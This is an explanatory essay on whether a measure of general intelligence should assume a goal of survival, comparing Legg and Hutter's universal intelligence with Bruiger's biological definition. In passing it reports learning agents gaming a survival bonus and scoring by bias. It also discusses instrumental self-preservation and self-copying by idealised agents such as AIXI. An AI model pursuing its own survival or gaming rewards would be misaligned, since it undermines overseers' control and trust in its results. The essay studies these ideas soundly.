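# Should a measure of general intelligence presuppose a goal of survival?

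## What a measure of intelligence is and where survival can enter it

A measure of intelligence is a rule that gives a system a score or a rank for how intelligent it is. An IQ test is such a rule for people. Some researchers want a measure of general intelligence that would also cover animals, computer programs and anything else that acts, even if these systems have no senses, body or way of life in common. Living things have to stay alive, so it is natural to connect their intelligence with their success at surviving, but a chess program has no such need. The question is whether a general measure should presuppose that the systems it covers aim to survive. It belongs to philosophy and to decision theory, which studies how an agent with given goals and beliefs ought to choose. Psychologists' definitions do not settle it. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) includes one that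 refers to abilities "required for survival and advancement within a particular culture" and others that mention only learning or solving new problems.

### What it takes to give a score

*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) sets out the usual vocabulary, which comes from computer science. The agent, whose intelligence is being measured, is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. The environment is whatever the agent acts on and observes, and it can be as large as a world or as small as a game of tic-tac-toe. Scoring the agent also requires an objective, to separate doing well from doing badly. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent without an objective might be called intelligent in the abstract, but its intelligence would then have "no observable consequences". Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, finds it hard, if not impossible, to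 define rationality without the notion of a goal.

A measure of intelligence needs a standard of success, and the agent needs a way to learn that standard. Building the goal into the agent would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would rule out dogs and cats. Legg and Hutter instead use reward, a number the agent receives that measures how well it is doing by the test's standard. In one of their examples, the agent senses temperature and receives a reward of 0 for cold, 1 for warm, 0.3 for hot and 0 for roasting. Every agent in this framework has the same goal in the narrow sense of collecting reward, but in a broader sense its goal is whatever the environment's designer rewards, such as warmth or winning at chess.

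Legg and Hutter acknowledge that reward is strictly an interpretation of the environment's state. A universe, as they put it, has no notion of reward for particular agents, so somebody has to supply the standard. The most accurate model would place a separate goal system between the agent and the environment, but they include it in the environment for convenience.

A small example shows how much the score for the same behaviour depends on that choice. An agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze of seven cells. There is food at the end of the left arm and an open door at the end of the right arm, each four moves from the start. In a run of twenty moves, the agent walks straight to the food and stays there. If the tester gives a point for every move that ends on the food, the agent gets 17 points, the maximum possible. If the tester gives a point for leaving by the door, the agent gets nothing.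 If the tester gives a point for each different cell the agent stands on, including the start, the agent gets 5 out of 7.

Scoring the agent on whether it is alive at the end does not avoid the difficulty, because the score then depends on what can kill it. If agents starve after ten moves without food, this one has done perfectly. If nothing in the maze can harm them, an agent that never left the start has done just as well.

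Something close to this happens in real tests. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) presents a set of very simple worlds for diagnosing faults in programs that learn from human demonstrations or preferences. In one world with three states, the agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third, which ends the run early. Every step earns +1 in one version and −1 in the other. Two implementations of a common imitation method tended to prolong the run in both versions, so they matched the expert in the positive version and did worse than random choice in the negative one. Another implementation of the same method tended to end the run, and its results were reversed. None of the three had learned what the task required, and their good scores came from a built-in bias that happened to match the scoring.

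A low score may therefore mean that the agent is bad at the tester's goal, or that it is good at a different one. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, makes this point about living things, which may use a test to pursue their own goals. He adds that reward makes no difference to a system unless the system values it, and he doubts that present machines value anything. Legg and Hutter's framework does not depend on whether the agent values reward, because it scores the reward the agent collects.

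An agent's score also depends on how long the tester counts rewards. Legg and Hutter compare two agents in a world where each action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. One agent picks at random. The other picks 0 for the first 100 cycles, then 1 until cycle 5,000, and at random after that. After 100 cycles, the random agent has 50 points on average and the other has none. By cycle 200 they are level. By cycle 5,000 the random agent has 2,500 points and the other has 4,900, but in the long run both earn the same average reward per cycle. Which agent is better depends on how one weighs early rewards against late ones, and a single score has to include some such weighting. This matters a good deal for survival, since only an agent that lasts can collect late rewards.

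Finally, a general measure has to cover many environments, not just one maze, and assign a weight to each. Legg and Hutter's measure does this, treating intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

### Four places for survival

Survival can enter a measure of general intelligence as the definition of intelligence, as something that earns points, as a condition for continuing to be scored, or as the reason for valuing intelligence. Writers on the subject do not always distinguish these roles.

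Bruiger defines intelligence, biologically, as "the ability to survive." *Does intelligence imply contradiction?* (Frosini, 2008) measures intelligence by survival time in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. An observer follows a shape in the grid, and the shape's intelligence is the number of time steps for which the observer can find it, minus one. A small moving pattern that lasts fifteen steps before it crashes into a block has an intelligence of 14. Frosini also applies the idea beyond biological life. Surviving, he writes, "simply means remaining a player in the game", and the number of puzzles a contestant solves in a competition can count as a length of life.

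The Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, which documents a simulated one-legged robot that researchers use to test learning programs, is a good example of awarding points for survival. The robot earns reward for moving forward and loses a little for large forces at its joints. It also gets one point for every time step at which it is "healthy", which roughly means upright. A run lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a robot that only kept its balance could collect up to about 1,000 points, compared with a reward threshold of 3,800.

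Such points can help in training without being part of the standard of success. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained a simulated walker with a survival bonus of 0, 1 or 5 per step, then tested every version without the bonus, so the final score gave no direct credit for survival. The walker trained with a bonus of 1 clearly did best. With no bonus, the learning program had too much trouble discovering a basic gait. With too large a bonus, it learned to collect the bonus and neglect the rest of the task.

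The hopper also shows survival as a condition. By default the run ends when the robot falls, and this rule is set separately from the health points, so either can be used without the other. If an experimenter sets the points to zero and keeps the rule, staying upright earns nothing, but a robot that falls loses all the forward reward it might still have collected. If the experimenter keeps the points and drops the rule, a fallen robot misses out on a point at each step and the run goes on.

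A rule that scoring stops at death favours survival only if the agent has something to gain by continuing. In the world of Freire and colleagues where every step loses the agent a point, the best thing it can do is end the run at once. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes the same effect in tasks that end when the agent succeeds, where learners given only positive rewards delay finishing and learners given only negative rewards hurry to finish.

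Survival can be a reason for valuing intelligence without affecting how intelligence is scored. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) separates the survival value of intelligence, meaning its contribution to how long a species persists, from its usefulness for other ends and from any worth it has in itself. Klotz doubts that clever species last longer, but someone who values intelligence because they believe this can still measure it with a puzzle test that does not involve survival.

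A measure can also define intelligence as the ability to survive without making survival part of the test. A biologist who agrees with Bruiger might estimate an animal's ability to survive from puzzles that predict it, without giving points for staying alive or using a test that death can cut short. Someone can also accept this definition without wanting more of this kind of intelligence. Bruiger thinks that machines with it would pursue their own existence, possibly against ours, and he would prefer that people build tools that stay under human control. People probably confuse the definition, the points and the condition partly because all three coincide in cases like Frosini's, where each step an agent survives adds one to its score until it dies.

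### Survival of what

"Survival" can mean several things. Self-preservation is when an individual agent acts to keep itself in existence. Reproduction is when it makes new individuals, and some animals die from doing so. Lineage persistence is how long a species or line of descent lasts, whatever happens to its individual members. For software, survival can also mean that a pattern continues. If the same program runs on two machines and somebody switches one off, one run has ended but the program still exists. Hutter points out that copying a living thing in a virtual world might require only the memory to store it and the computing power to run it. He also expects that AIXI, his idealised and uncomputable agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, would probably make copies or descendants of itself if it believed they would be useful for its goals.

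A test has to pick one of these, and the choice is not always obvious from its name. *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (Zhan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) bases its "Survival Game" on a simplified picture of natural selection. The members of a species queue outside a room and go in one at a time to answer a question. A member who answers wrongly vanishes, but one right answer is enough for the species to pass, even if 999 of its 1,000 members have vanished. The species passes or fails as a whole, and fewer wrong answers count as higher intelligence.

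The senses can also conflict. Klotz cites a 2007 study by Sol and colleagues, which found that birds with relatively larger brains die at lower rates in the wild, and a 2016 study by Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues, which found that mammals with larger brains run a greater risk of extinction. The explanation for the mammals is that large brains go with longer gestation, later weaning and smaller litters. Klotz concludes that the same trait helps the individual and endangers the species. The evidence is less clear than that, because one study covers birds and the other mammals. But the mechanism is plausible, and if it holds, a measure built on individual survival would rank large-brained animals above small-brained ones, and a measure built on lineage persistence would reverse that order from the same facts.

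### Final and instrumental goals

The agent in the maze might want the food for its own sake, or because eating lets it go on to explore the rest of the maze. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps with something else. Philosophers make the same distinction about value. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) explain final value as the value a thing has "as an end" and not for the sake of something else.

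Survival can be a final goal or an instrumental one. Bruiger holds that life's final goal is its own continuation. For a delivery robot that avoids traffic because it couldn't deliver parcels if it were crushed, survival is an instrumental goal. An observer usually couldn't tell the two kinds of goal apart from the agent's behavior. They lead to different behavior when the agent's destruction would serve its other goals, or when it has no other goals left to pursue, as when the robot has delivered its last parcel.

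These distinctions lead to three views of the main question. Bruiger defends the view that intelligence is at bottom the ability to stay alive, so a measure that leaves out survival doesn't measure intelligence. Legg and Hutter see intelligence as the ability to reach goals of any sort, with survival as one goal among many. The third view builds on *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), in which Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, but that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental ones. If self-preservation is among them, a measure need not assume a goal of survival, because most goals lead to it anyway.

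These views differ on four questions. The first is what existing definitions and tests presuppose, since each side claims to describe what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. The second is whether a formula that specifies no goal still gives higher scores to agents that stay alive, which would make it less neutral than it appears. The third is practical: whether anyone can design a test of survival that doesn't give the highest scores to things that merely last. The fourth is empirical: whether intelligence helps those who have it survive and, if so, whether the individual or the lineage benefits.

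## The view that intelligence is the ability to survive

Bruiger argues that a reasonable definition of intelligence must be based in biology, and that biologically, intelligence is the ability to survive. He reasons that people formed the concept of intelligence by comparing living creatures, first one another and then other animals, and that the final goal of a living creature is to go on living. He also argues that things matter only to a system that depends on its surroundings for its existence, as living creatures do. Nothing matters to a mere tool, so any intelligence it shows belongs to whoever made it or uses it.

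He also argues by elimination. He thinks that if intelligence need not be like ours or come from natural selection, only the laws of physics would limit what could count as intelligence, and there might be no consistent basis for a definition. This will persuade only readers who see no third basis, and Legg and Hutter believe the ability to reach goals is one. His case therefore depends mostly on its premises. Even if they are all true, they don't establish his conclusion, because a definition can be based on biology without mentioning survival. Animals learn, for example, so a definition of intelligence as learning from experience would be biological too.

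### Where the concept comes from

Bruiger's history of the concept is plausible, but it doesn't obviously support his view. He says the concept comes from comparisons among human beings. Those comparisons were of living people, and they were based on how well people reasoned, learned or spoke, not on how likely they were to die. Survival came in later, as something test scores might predict. Bruiger quotes a 2017 review by Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, which lists health and survival among the outcomes that go with a high *g*, the general factor that psychologists infer from people's scores on different mental tests. If *g* predicts survival, then *g* and survival are different things.

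Aeon's *Why intelligence exists only in the eye of the beholder* starts from much the same history and reaches the opposite conclusion. It describes intelligence as a "hominin-shaped heuristic", a quick way for people to recognise qualities they value in each other. On this account, the concept was never about organisms in general, so nobody should expect it to fit bacteria. Bruiger nearly agrees, writing that intelligence is always measured by someone, with a particular yardstick and for particular purposes. He needs a further reason to think survival is the right yardstick, and he looks for it in the nature of living things.

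### Staying within limits

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, had already connected the brain with survival in exact terms. He was one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) treats survival as a kind of stability. Suppose that a mouse is alive in each of the states M₁ to Mₖ, and that a cat's attack is an operation C that changes the mouse's state. If the mouse is so skilled that it always survives, then C(M₁), C(M₂) and the rest are all in the original list. Ashby calls a set of states stable when an operation never leads out of it, so the mouse's survival is the same thing as the stability of this set.

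Ashby uses the essential variables to decide which states belong on the list. These are the quantities that an organism must keep within physiological limits to stay alive. Di Paolo (2006) gives body temperature, sugar level and oxygen intake as examples in a lecture on Ashby, and defines behaviour as adaptive if it helps to keep such variables within viable limits. *Design for a Self-Regenerating Organization* uses the example of a kitten that stays close enough to a fire to keep warm but not so close that it burns. The kitten's senses guide its movements from moment to moment. A second, slower feedback loop carries information about the kitten's essential variables, and in Ashby's theory it changes how the kitten reacts when those variables leave their limits.

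Ashby built a machine on this principle in the 1940s and called it the homeostat. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat*, when an experimenter disturbs a variable, the machine changes its own structure in steps until it finds a behaviour that keeps the variable within the desired limits.

Ashby thought that natural selection favours genes that put a good regulator between an organism and whatever disturbs its essential variables, because a better regulator gives the organism a larger chance of survival, other things being equal. Conant and Ashby describe the brain as "a complex regulator for its owner's survival". This is the nearest thing to a scientific foundation for Bruiger's definition, but it supports only the weaker claim that intelligence is one means to survival among several. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby lists eyes, roots, cilia, shells and claws as things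 that raise the chance of survival, then adds that the brain does too. A tortoise's shell helps it survive, and nobody thinks the shell is intelligent. The ability to survive comes from all these means together, so intelligence can't be the same thing as that ability.

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that what makes a system living is autopoiesis, meaning that it continually produces its own parts and boundary. A cell's chemical reactions produce its membrane, and the membrane holds together the ingredients that the reactions need. A car factory, by contrast, produces something other than itself. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) trace enactivism's idea of autonomy to this theory. Enactivism is a school of cognitive science that explains the mind through an organism's interactions with its world. Bruiger takes from autopoiesis the idea that an organism's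 chief product is itself, and concludes that its final goal is to continue existing.

The theory alone doesn't support that conclusion. A process can keep itself going without anything aiming at that result. Natural selection explains why the organisms we find are good at staying alive, since the others died out, but it doesn't follow that each of them pursues survival for its own sake. Bruiger's own wording allows for this, since he writes that selection leaves only systems that behave in ways that "preserve, or at least permit, their continuing existence." A songbird's singing, for example, permits its continued existence even if the bird doesn't sing in order to survive.

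Reproduction is also a problem for this view. Bruiger says an organism's purposes concern its own well-being "or that of its kind", which allows for a parent that dies defending its young. But autopoiesis describes an individual that produces its own body, and a species has no membrane or metabolism. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect an organism to serve its kind at its own expense.

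Humans are the hardest case for this view. Bruiger grants that a conscious person's tasks are not necessarily those of the biological organism. A mathematician who ruins her health to finish a proof is still using her intelligence, and it would be odd to say that she used less of it than if she had rested.

### Things that matter

Bruiger's best premise is about stakes. He says that a meal matters to a dog because the dog would starve without food, and that rewards work in training because the dog already has needs of its own. Depending on something can't be enough to make it matter, since a robot vacuum cleaner depends on its charger and a candle flame depends on oxygen, yet nothing seems to matter to either. Bruiger therefore also requires that the system produce and maintain itself. He points out that an animal consists of cells that can repair and rearrange themselves, whereas a machine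 that repairs itself might still consist of parts that can't. Jaeger (2023) also contrasts living systems with computing systems, and considers it extremely unlikely that true agency will emerge in artificial ones.

The American philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that "the trouble with Artificial Intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." Sher quotes the line in *Suicide* while discussing the enactivist claim that machines lack intelligence because they have no interest in preserving themselves. But the line comes from an article about understanding natural language, and someone can give a damn about things other than their own existence, such as a friend or a piece of music.

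Sher also argues that survival is not the mark of human-like intelligence. Engineers can already give a machine routines for protecting itself, he says, and these show only that somebody wanted to protect an expensive asset. He proposes the capacity to contemplate ending one's own existence as a better sign. But engineers could program the outward signs of that too, and it would test for likeness to humans rather than for intelligence in general. His point about protective routines still holds, since a machine that keeps itself running may not care about anything.

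Some evidence suggests that a stake in one's own body improves thinking, at least in people. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio describes a patient he calls Elliot, whose frontal lobes were damaged by a tumour and the operation to remove it. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests, but he made disastrous decisions and could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort some documents. Damasio argues that feelings, which depend on the brain's monitoring and regulation of the body, normally mark some options as bad before a person weighs them. Without these signals, Elliot had too many options and no sense of which ones mattered.

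This partly supports Bruiger, because it ties good judgement to the regulation that keeps a body alive. But it also shows that people can lose that judgement and still score highly on tests, so a defender of ordinary tests could say that Elliot's intelligence was intact and he lacked something else. It is also about how human brains make decisions, so it leaves open whether a system without a body could make good ones by other means.

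Hossaini's *Modelling the Threat from AI* shows that one can accept Bruiger's contrast between organisms and machines without accepting his definition of intelligence. Hossaini says that organisms use energy from their environment to maintain and reproduce themselves, while current AI systems pursue goals that others assign. But he treats this biological agency as independent of high intelligence, and worries that digital systems could acquire it without being especially clever. If that possibility is coherent, self-maintenance and intelligence are different things.

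### Whose intelligence a tool has

Bruiger says that a guided missile or an expert system has no goals of its own, only its designer's, and that its intelligence is also the designer's. The claim about goals is reasonable, but the claim about intelligence doesn't follow from it, because a goal can belong to one person and the skill used to pursue it to another. If a man hires a grandmaster to win a tournament for him, she uses her own skill to pursue his goal.

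Chess programs are a problem for the premise that a program's ability belongs to its programmer, because they beat the people who write them. If the chess ability were the programmer's, she would have an ability that she can't use when she plays. Bruiger would say that she has automated a skill that people value so that it works better than before. That describes her achievement, but a tester who wants to predict the result of the next game needs to know how strong the program is. The premise is more convincing for a pocket calculator, whose designer knew the method and wrote it down, than for a program that learns its own method.

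Whether a skill belongs to a system also can't depend on who made the system. People bred sheepdogs to serve shepherds, but the skill at herding still belongs to the dog. Bruiger can reply that a dog is an organism with its own life and a chess program is not. But then the premise about tools adds nothing to the premise about what matters to a system, and Bruiger still needs to argue that a skill can belong only to something with a stake in the result.

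### A model with survival as its main task

Kolonin and Krykov (2026), in *Computational Concept of the Psyche*, try to turn a view of this kind into a design for artificial agents. They call the survival of an individual, society or species "the fundamental problem", and they treat intelligence as the part of the psyche that makes decisions to satisfy an agent's needs. They propose "survival energy", the biological or electrical energy a system requires for its activities, as a common measure for comparing different needs.

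In their model, an agent has a list of needs. Each need has a long-term priority, x, and a current level of dissatisfaction, y. The agent's reward for an action is the drop in dissatisfaction for each need, multiplied by that need's priority and added up:

r = x · (yₜ − yₜ₊₁)

They add further terms for predictability and energy efficiency. For example, an agent might give food a priority of 0.7 and novelty a priority of 0.3. It eats a dull meal, so its hunger falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and its unmet need for novelty rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The reward is 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.30. With priorities of 0.2 for food and 0.8 for novelty, the reward for the same meal is −0.20. Survival counts only as much as the designer's priorities make it count, so an agent with a low priority for food could collect plenty of reward while starving.

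Kolonin and Krykov more or less acknowledge this when they write that survival is "only one" of the basic needs. They had already made the remark in an earlier Russian paper, *Вычислительная концепция психики* (2025). Treating survival as one need among several brings their position closer to Legg and Hutter's than to Bruiger's, because intelligence becomes skill at satisfying whatever needs the agent has.

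They also propose an "intelligence coefficient", for which they give no formula, and suggest that maximising it could be the main indicator of how effective an AI system is. At one point they say that its value shows how much intellectual effort went into creating or acquiring an object or some knowledge, which would make it a record of past work rather than a measure of ability. Elsewhere they say that the strength of general intelligence depends on the number of dimensions and the complexity of the agent's space of needs. But an animal that makes its own vitamin C has one need fewer than an animal that must find it in food, and that is no reason to call it less intelligent.

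In their only experiment, an agent had to learn to play table tennis against a wall. It had four needs: to gain rewards for good shots, avoid penalties for misses, meet novel situations and find events predictable. When penalties counted as much as rewards, the agent learned more slowly, and in some conditions it never learned the game, because the penalties discouraged it from exploring. It learned reliably when rewards counted for more. The experiment didn't test survival, but it suggests that an agent too concerned with avoiding harm may learn less, which is a difficulty for anyone who equates intelligence with self-protection.

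### Bacteria, cockroaches and people

The main objection to Bruiger's definition is that it makes every living thing intelligent and may rank the wrong ones highest. Bacteria live in hot springs, in the seabed and inside other organisms. Cockroaches thrive on scraps in buildings on most continents. If intelligence is the ability to survive, it is hard to see why a person should score higher than either.

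Bruiger accepts the first half of this. He writes that all living things are "tautologically successful, therefore intelligent", and that every living species is by definition smart enough for its present niche. Reflexes and instincts are no less intelligent than reasoning if they serve the organism. Taken literally, this gives a measure with only two values, one for living species and one for extinct ones, so it can't distinguish a chimpanzee from a mushroom.

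Ranking things by survival requires a quantity, such as the number of years a lineage has lasted, the range of conditions in which its members can live, or the chance that an individual will be alive next year. Bacteria do extremely well on the first two. Large, slow-breeding animals may do better on the third, since a single bacterium often lives only briefly, but a giant tortoise would then rank above humans. Frosini's measure, which counts the steps for which a pattern lasts, would rank a boulder above them all if it were applied outside his grid.

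A defender could accept these results and blame human vanity for making them look absurd. People have been wrong before about which animals are clever, and Bruiger is right that testers tend to choose tasks that suit human senses and goals. But Bruiger's explanation of why not all species evolve bigger and more powerful brains, despite the benefits of general intelligence, raises a problem for this reply. He says that stable conditions favour automatic behaviour suited to particular tasks, while general intelligence requires a lot of brain tissue, which takes a lot of energy to maintain, and improves an animal's fitness less directly. This explanation is sensible, but only if intelligence is something other than the ability to survive, since a greater ability to survive would help an animal survive by definition.

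So Bruiger uses "intelligence" in two ways. His definition covers everything that keeps an organism alive, but in his account of evolution the word means a flexible way of dealing with problems, which some species can do without. A measure of general intelligence needs the second meaning.

### Whether adaptivity gives a ranking

The best reply to the bacteria objection comes from the tradition that Bruiger draws on. Di Paolo and Thompson say that later work extended the theory of autopoiesis and perhaps departed from it, and they list adaptivity, which Di Paolo set out in 2005, among the added concepts. Under autopoiesis alone, a cell either goes on producing itself or it doesn't, so a cell that is about to fail is as autopoietic as a healthy one. Adaptivity is an organism's capacity to regulate itself in relation to the limits within which it can live. An adaptive organism can register that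 it is drifting towards a limit and act before reaching it.

Three imaginary animals in a hot summer show the difference between bare survival and adaptivity. Each dies if its body temperature passes 42 degrees. One pants when its temperature reaches 41, another moves into the shade as soon as the sun comes out, and the third digs a burrow in spring. If all three live through the summer, a measure of bare survival gives them the same score. They differ in adaptivity because they respond to the danger at different points and by different means. A tortoise's shell doesn't count as adaptivity, because it protects the animal without registering or regulating anything.

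Bruiger could easily adopt this reply, since he already describes an organism as an adaptive autopoietic system. He could then say that bacteria have some intelligence and people have more, because people foresee more kinds of danger and have more ways to avoid them. This is an improvement on a measure with only two values.

It doesn't yet produce a score, though. An organism can be more adaptive because it regulates more variables, reacts earlier, copes with a wider range of disturbances or uses less energy to cope, and it can have one of these advantages without the others. The burrowing animal in the example reacts earliest, but it wastes its effort if the summer turns out cool.

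*What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) defines one system as more adaptable than another if it can complete all the tasks the other can and others besides. This definition avoids weighing tasks against each other, but it leaves many pairs of systems unranked. Suppose that a person can survive a flood, a hard winter and a bottle marked as poison, while a cockroach can survive a flood, a fall from a roof and a month with only crumbs to eat. Neither is more adaptable, because each can survive something the other can't. To rank them, a tester must give each danger a weight. Equal weights produce a tie, extra weight for falls favours the cockroach, and extra weight for winters favours the person, so the ranking comes from the tester's choices about dangers rather than from the idea of survival.

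Comparisons of adaptivity work better between similar systems. If one crow can do everything another crow does to stay alive, and can also learn to avoid a new trap, it is more adaptive. Adaptivity therefore gives a usable partial ranking, mostly among similar systems, but a general measure has to compare dissimilar ones.

A survival standard may also fail to distinguish between outcomes within the safe limits. Barrett argues that adding adaptivity and agency to the theory still leaves the nature of value unclear, and asks whether a "purely proscriptive form of normativity" is enough. A proscriptive standard only rules things out. Limits on body temperature, for example, rule out freezing and overheating, but they give an animal no reason to prefer one safe option to another. Two people who are equally safe and healthy would be equal by this standard, even if one speaks nine languages. The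 languages would sometimes help in a future danger, as a defender might say, but that doesn't explain well why speaking them takes intelligence.

The homeostat raises a deeper difficulty because it searches for a behaviour that keeps a variable within limits, and an experimenter could make that variable stand for anything. The skill is the same whether the limits mark the edge of life or a comfortable room temperature. If an organism's intelligence is how well it notices and corrects a drift towards failure, survival is only one difficult goal on which it can show that skill. Bruiger can fairly answer that the homeostat's limits belong to Ashby while an animal's limits are its own, but this difference doesn't show how well either system pursues its goal.

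### Birds and aircraft

Even if Bruiger is right that intelligence first appeared because it helped animals stay alive, the origin of a capacity doesn't settle what the capacity is. Feathers, for example, may have kept animals warm before they helped them fly. Similarly, people first learned about heat through their skin, but physicists now measure temperature without referring to skin.

Bruiger anticipates this objection and answers its supporters' favourite example, which is flight. People could build flying machines once they thought of flight apart from flapping wings, and one might hope to separate intelligence from biology in the same way. He replies that birds and aeroplanes share not only aerodynamics but also an intent to move freely in three dimensions and get from one place to another, which he calls "creaturely motives". In his view, intelligence has the same basis in biological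 needs as flight does.

He is right that aeroplanes exist because people wanted to travel. But that intent belongs to the passengers and the airline, and an engineer can measure an aeroplane's range or rate of climb without knowing about it. An unmanned glider that has slipped its tether is still flying. Biologists don't define flight as the ability to survive either, even though natural selection favoured it in birds because it helped them survive and breed. An ostrich survives without flying, and an albatross blown out to sea may fly well until it dies. If flight is the model, we should also be able to describe and measure intelligence separately from the benefits that led to its evolution.

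One could defend the importance of origins more carefully by appealing to some philosophers of biology, who identify an organ by the effect for which natural selection preserved it. On their theory, a heart too diseased to pump is still a heart because earlier hearts pumped blood, so history helps determine what a thing is. But the theory wouldn't support Bruiger's definition. The function of the heart is to pump blood, and doctors assess a heart by how well it pumps, even though pumping was selected only because it kept animals alive. By the same reasoning, the function of intelligence would be whatever brains did that kept animals alive, such as learning or predicting, and a measure of intelligence would test for that.

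Bruiger's other example is a stronger argument against his opponents. He says that describing what a baseball pitcher and a pitching machine do as "the same" action, "pitching", leaves out important details. The machine throws the ball, but the pitcher also studies the batter, hides his grip and decides what to throw next. Someone who compared them only by the speed of the ball would miss most of what the pitcher does. Anyone who separates intelligence from living things risks a similar mistake, because they have to decide which parts of what animals do belong to intelligence.

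## The view that a measure should leave the goal open

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) want a measure that names no particular goal. When they discuss tests for animals, they give survival one sentence and reject it as a standard because bacteria might then rank highest.

### From a phrase to a formula

Legg and Hutter set out to express the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" as a number. They begin with a single environment, where they measure an agent's ability by the total reward it can expect to collect. Chance may affect the agent's choices or what happens to it, so they average the total reward over all the ways a run could go, weighted by probability, and call this average V.

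But a run can go on forever, so the total might be infinite. The usual remedy is to shrink later rewards by a fixed proportion per step. If each step takes off 5%, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 when ten steps away and about 0.004 when a hundred steps away. An agent that discounts at this rate has little reason to look more than about twenty steps ahead, and any such limit is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe, for example, but not for chess. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a limit by admitting only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V then lies between 0 and 1, and each environment has its own balance of early and late rewards.

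Legg and Hutter take the "wide range" to be every environment that a computer program could simulate, including those that involve chance, as long as the program can compute the probabilities. There are infinitely many of these environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligence test might ask what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the rule 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers, and it gives 58. Testers mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler, so they already treat a preference for simple explanations as a sign of intelligence. An agent with this preference will do better on average if simple environments count for more.

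To measure simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, or K. The K of an environment is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it on some fixed computer, which they call the reference machine. Strings of digits also have a K. A trillion zeros in a row have a low one, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times, whereas a typical random string of that length has no program much shorter than itself. An environment μ gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves its weight. The score of an agent π, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence, is

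Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments μ.

The goal is now part of each environment, so the formula has no separate symbol for it. An environment's program determines what the agent observes and what earns it a reward. If one maze rewards reaching the food and an otherwise identical maze rewards leaving by the door, they are two environments, each with its own K. The sum also includes a maze that rewards staying alive and one that rewards jumping into a pit.

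### Two agents in three environments

Suppose there were only three environments: a guessing game with a K of 2, a maze with a K of 3, and a third environment with a K of 5 that gives reward only for staying alive. Real environments would have much longer programs, but small numbers make the sum easy to follow. Agent A is very good at the guessing game, poor at the maze, and always dies at once in the third environment. Agent B is mediocre at the first two and never dies in the third.

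| Environment | K | Weight | V for A | V for B | A's share of the score | B's share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| Maze | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| Staying alive | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.031 |
| Total | | | | | 0.25 | 0.231 |

A ranks higher, although it dies every time in the third environment. B's perfect record there adds only 0.031 to its score, which is less than A's lead of 0.05 from the other two environments. But this ranking depends on the length of the shortest program for the third environment. If it had 4 bits instead of 5, B's record would add 0.0625, and B would rank higher, with about 0.263 to A's 0.25.

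Legg and Hutter can't calculate agents' scores, because no program can compute K for every environment. Instead, they argue about how simple agents should rank. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would do extremely well in the chess environment and badly in almost every other, so its universal intelligence would be very low. A program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations should score higher, because it can exploit simple regularities in many environments.

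Looking ahead should raise the score further. In one of their environments, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward or climb for none. After climbing, it slides down for a larger reward. From the start, resting twice earns about 0.05, while climbing and sliding earns 0.25. An agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom, except when it moves at random.

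AIXI gets the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as one it might be in, gives each the starting weight 2^(−K), and adjusts the weights as it makes observations. Before each action, it considers every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI's top score isn't independent evidence for the measure, because Legg and Hutter derived the formula from an ordering of agents that Hutter had designed to reflect AIXI's equations.

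### Different goals and equal intelligence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The "almost" allows for exceptions, such as an agent whose final goal is to be stupid, which wouldn't stay intelligent for long. If the thesis is true, there could be highly intelligent agents that don't care whether they survive, and a measure that presupposed a goal of survival would misjudge them. In *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Michael Timothy Bennett observes that Legg and Hutter implicitly endorse the thesis, since their definition makes intelligence separable from goals.

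But the thesis alone can't refute Bruiger. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Bruiger could accept that such skill can be combined with any goal while denying that it amounts to intelligence. The way people compare intelligence in practice supports Bostrom's usage. A reader of detective stories can judge that the thief is cleverer than the detective without knowing which of them cares more about staying alive, and a historian can compare the intelligence of two generals who wanted opposite things.

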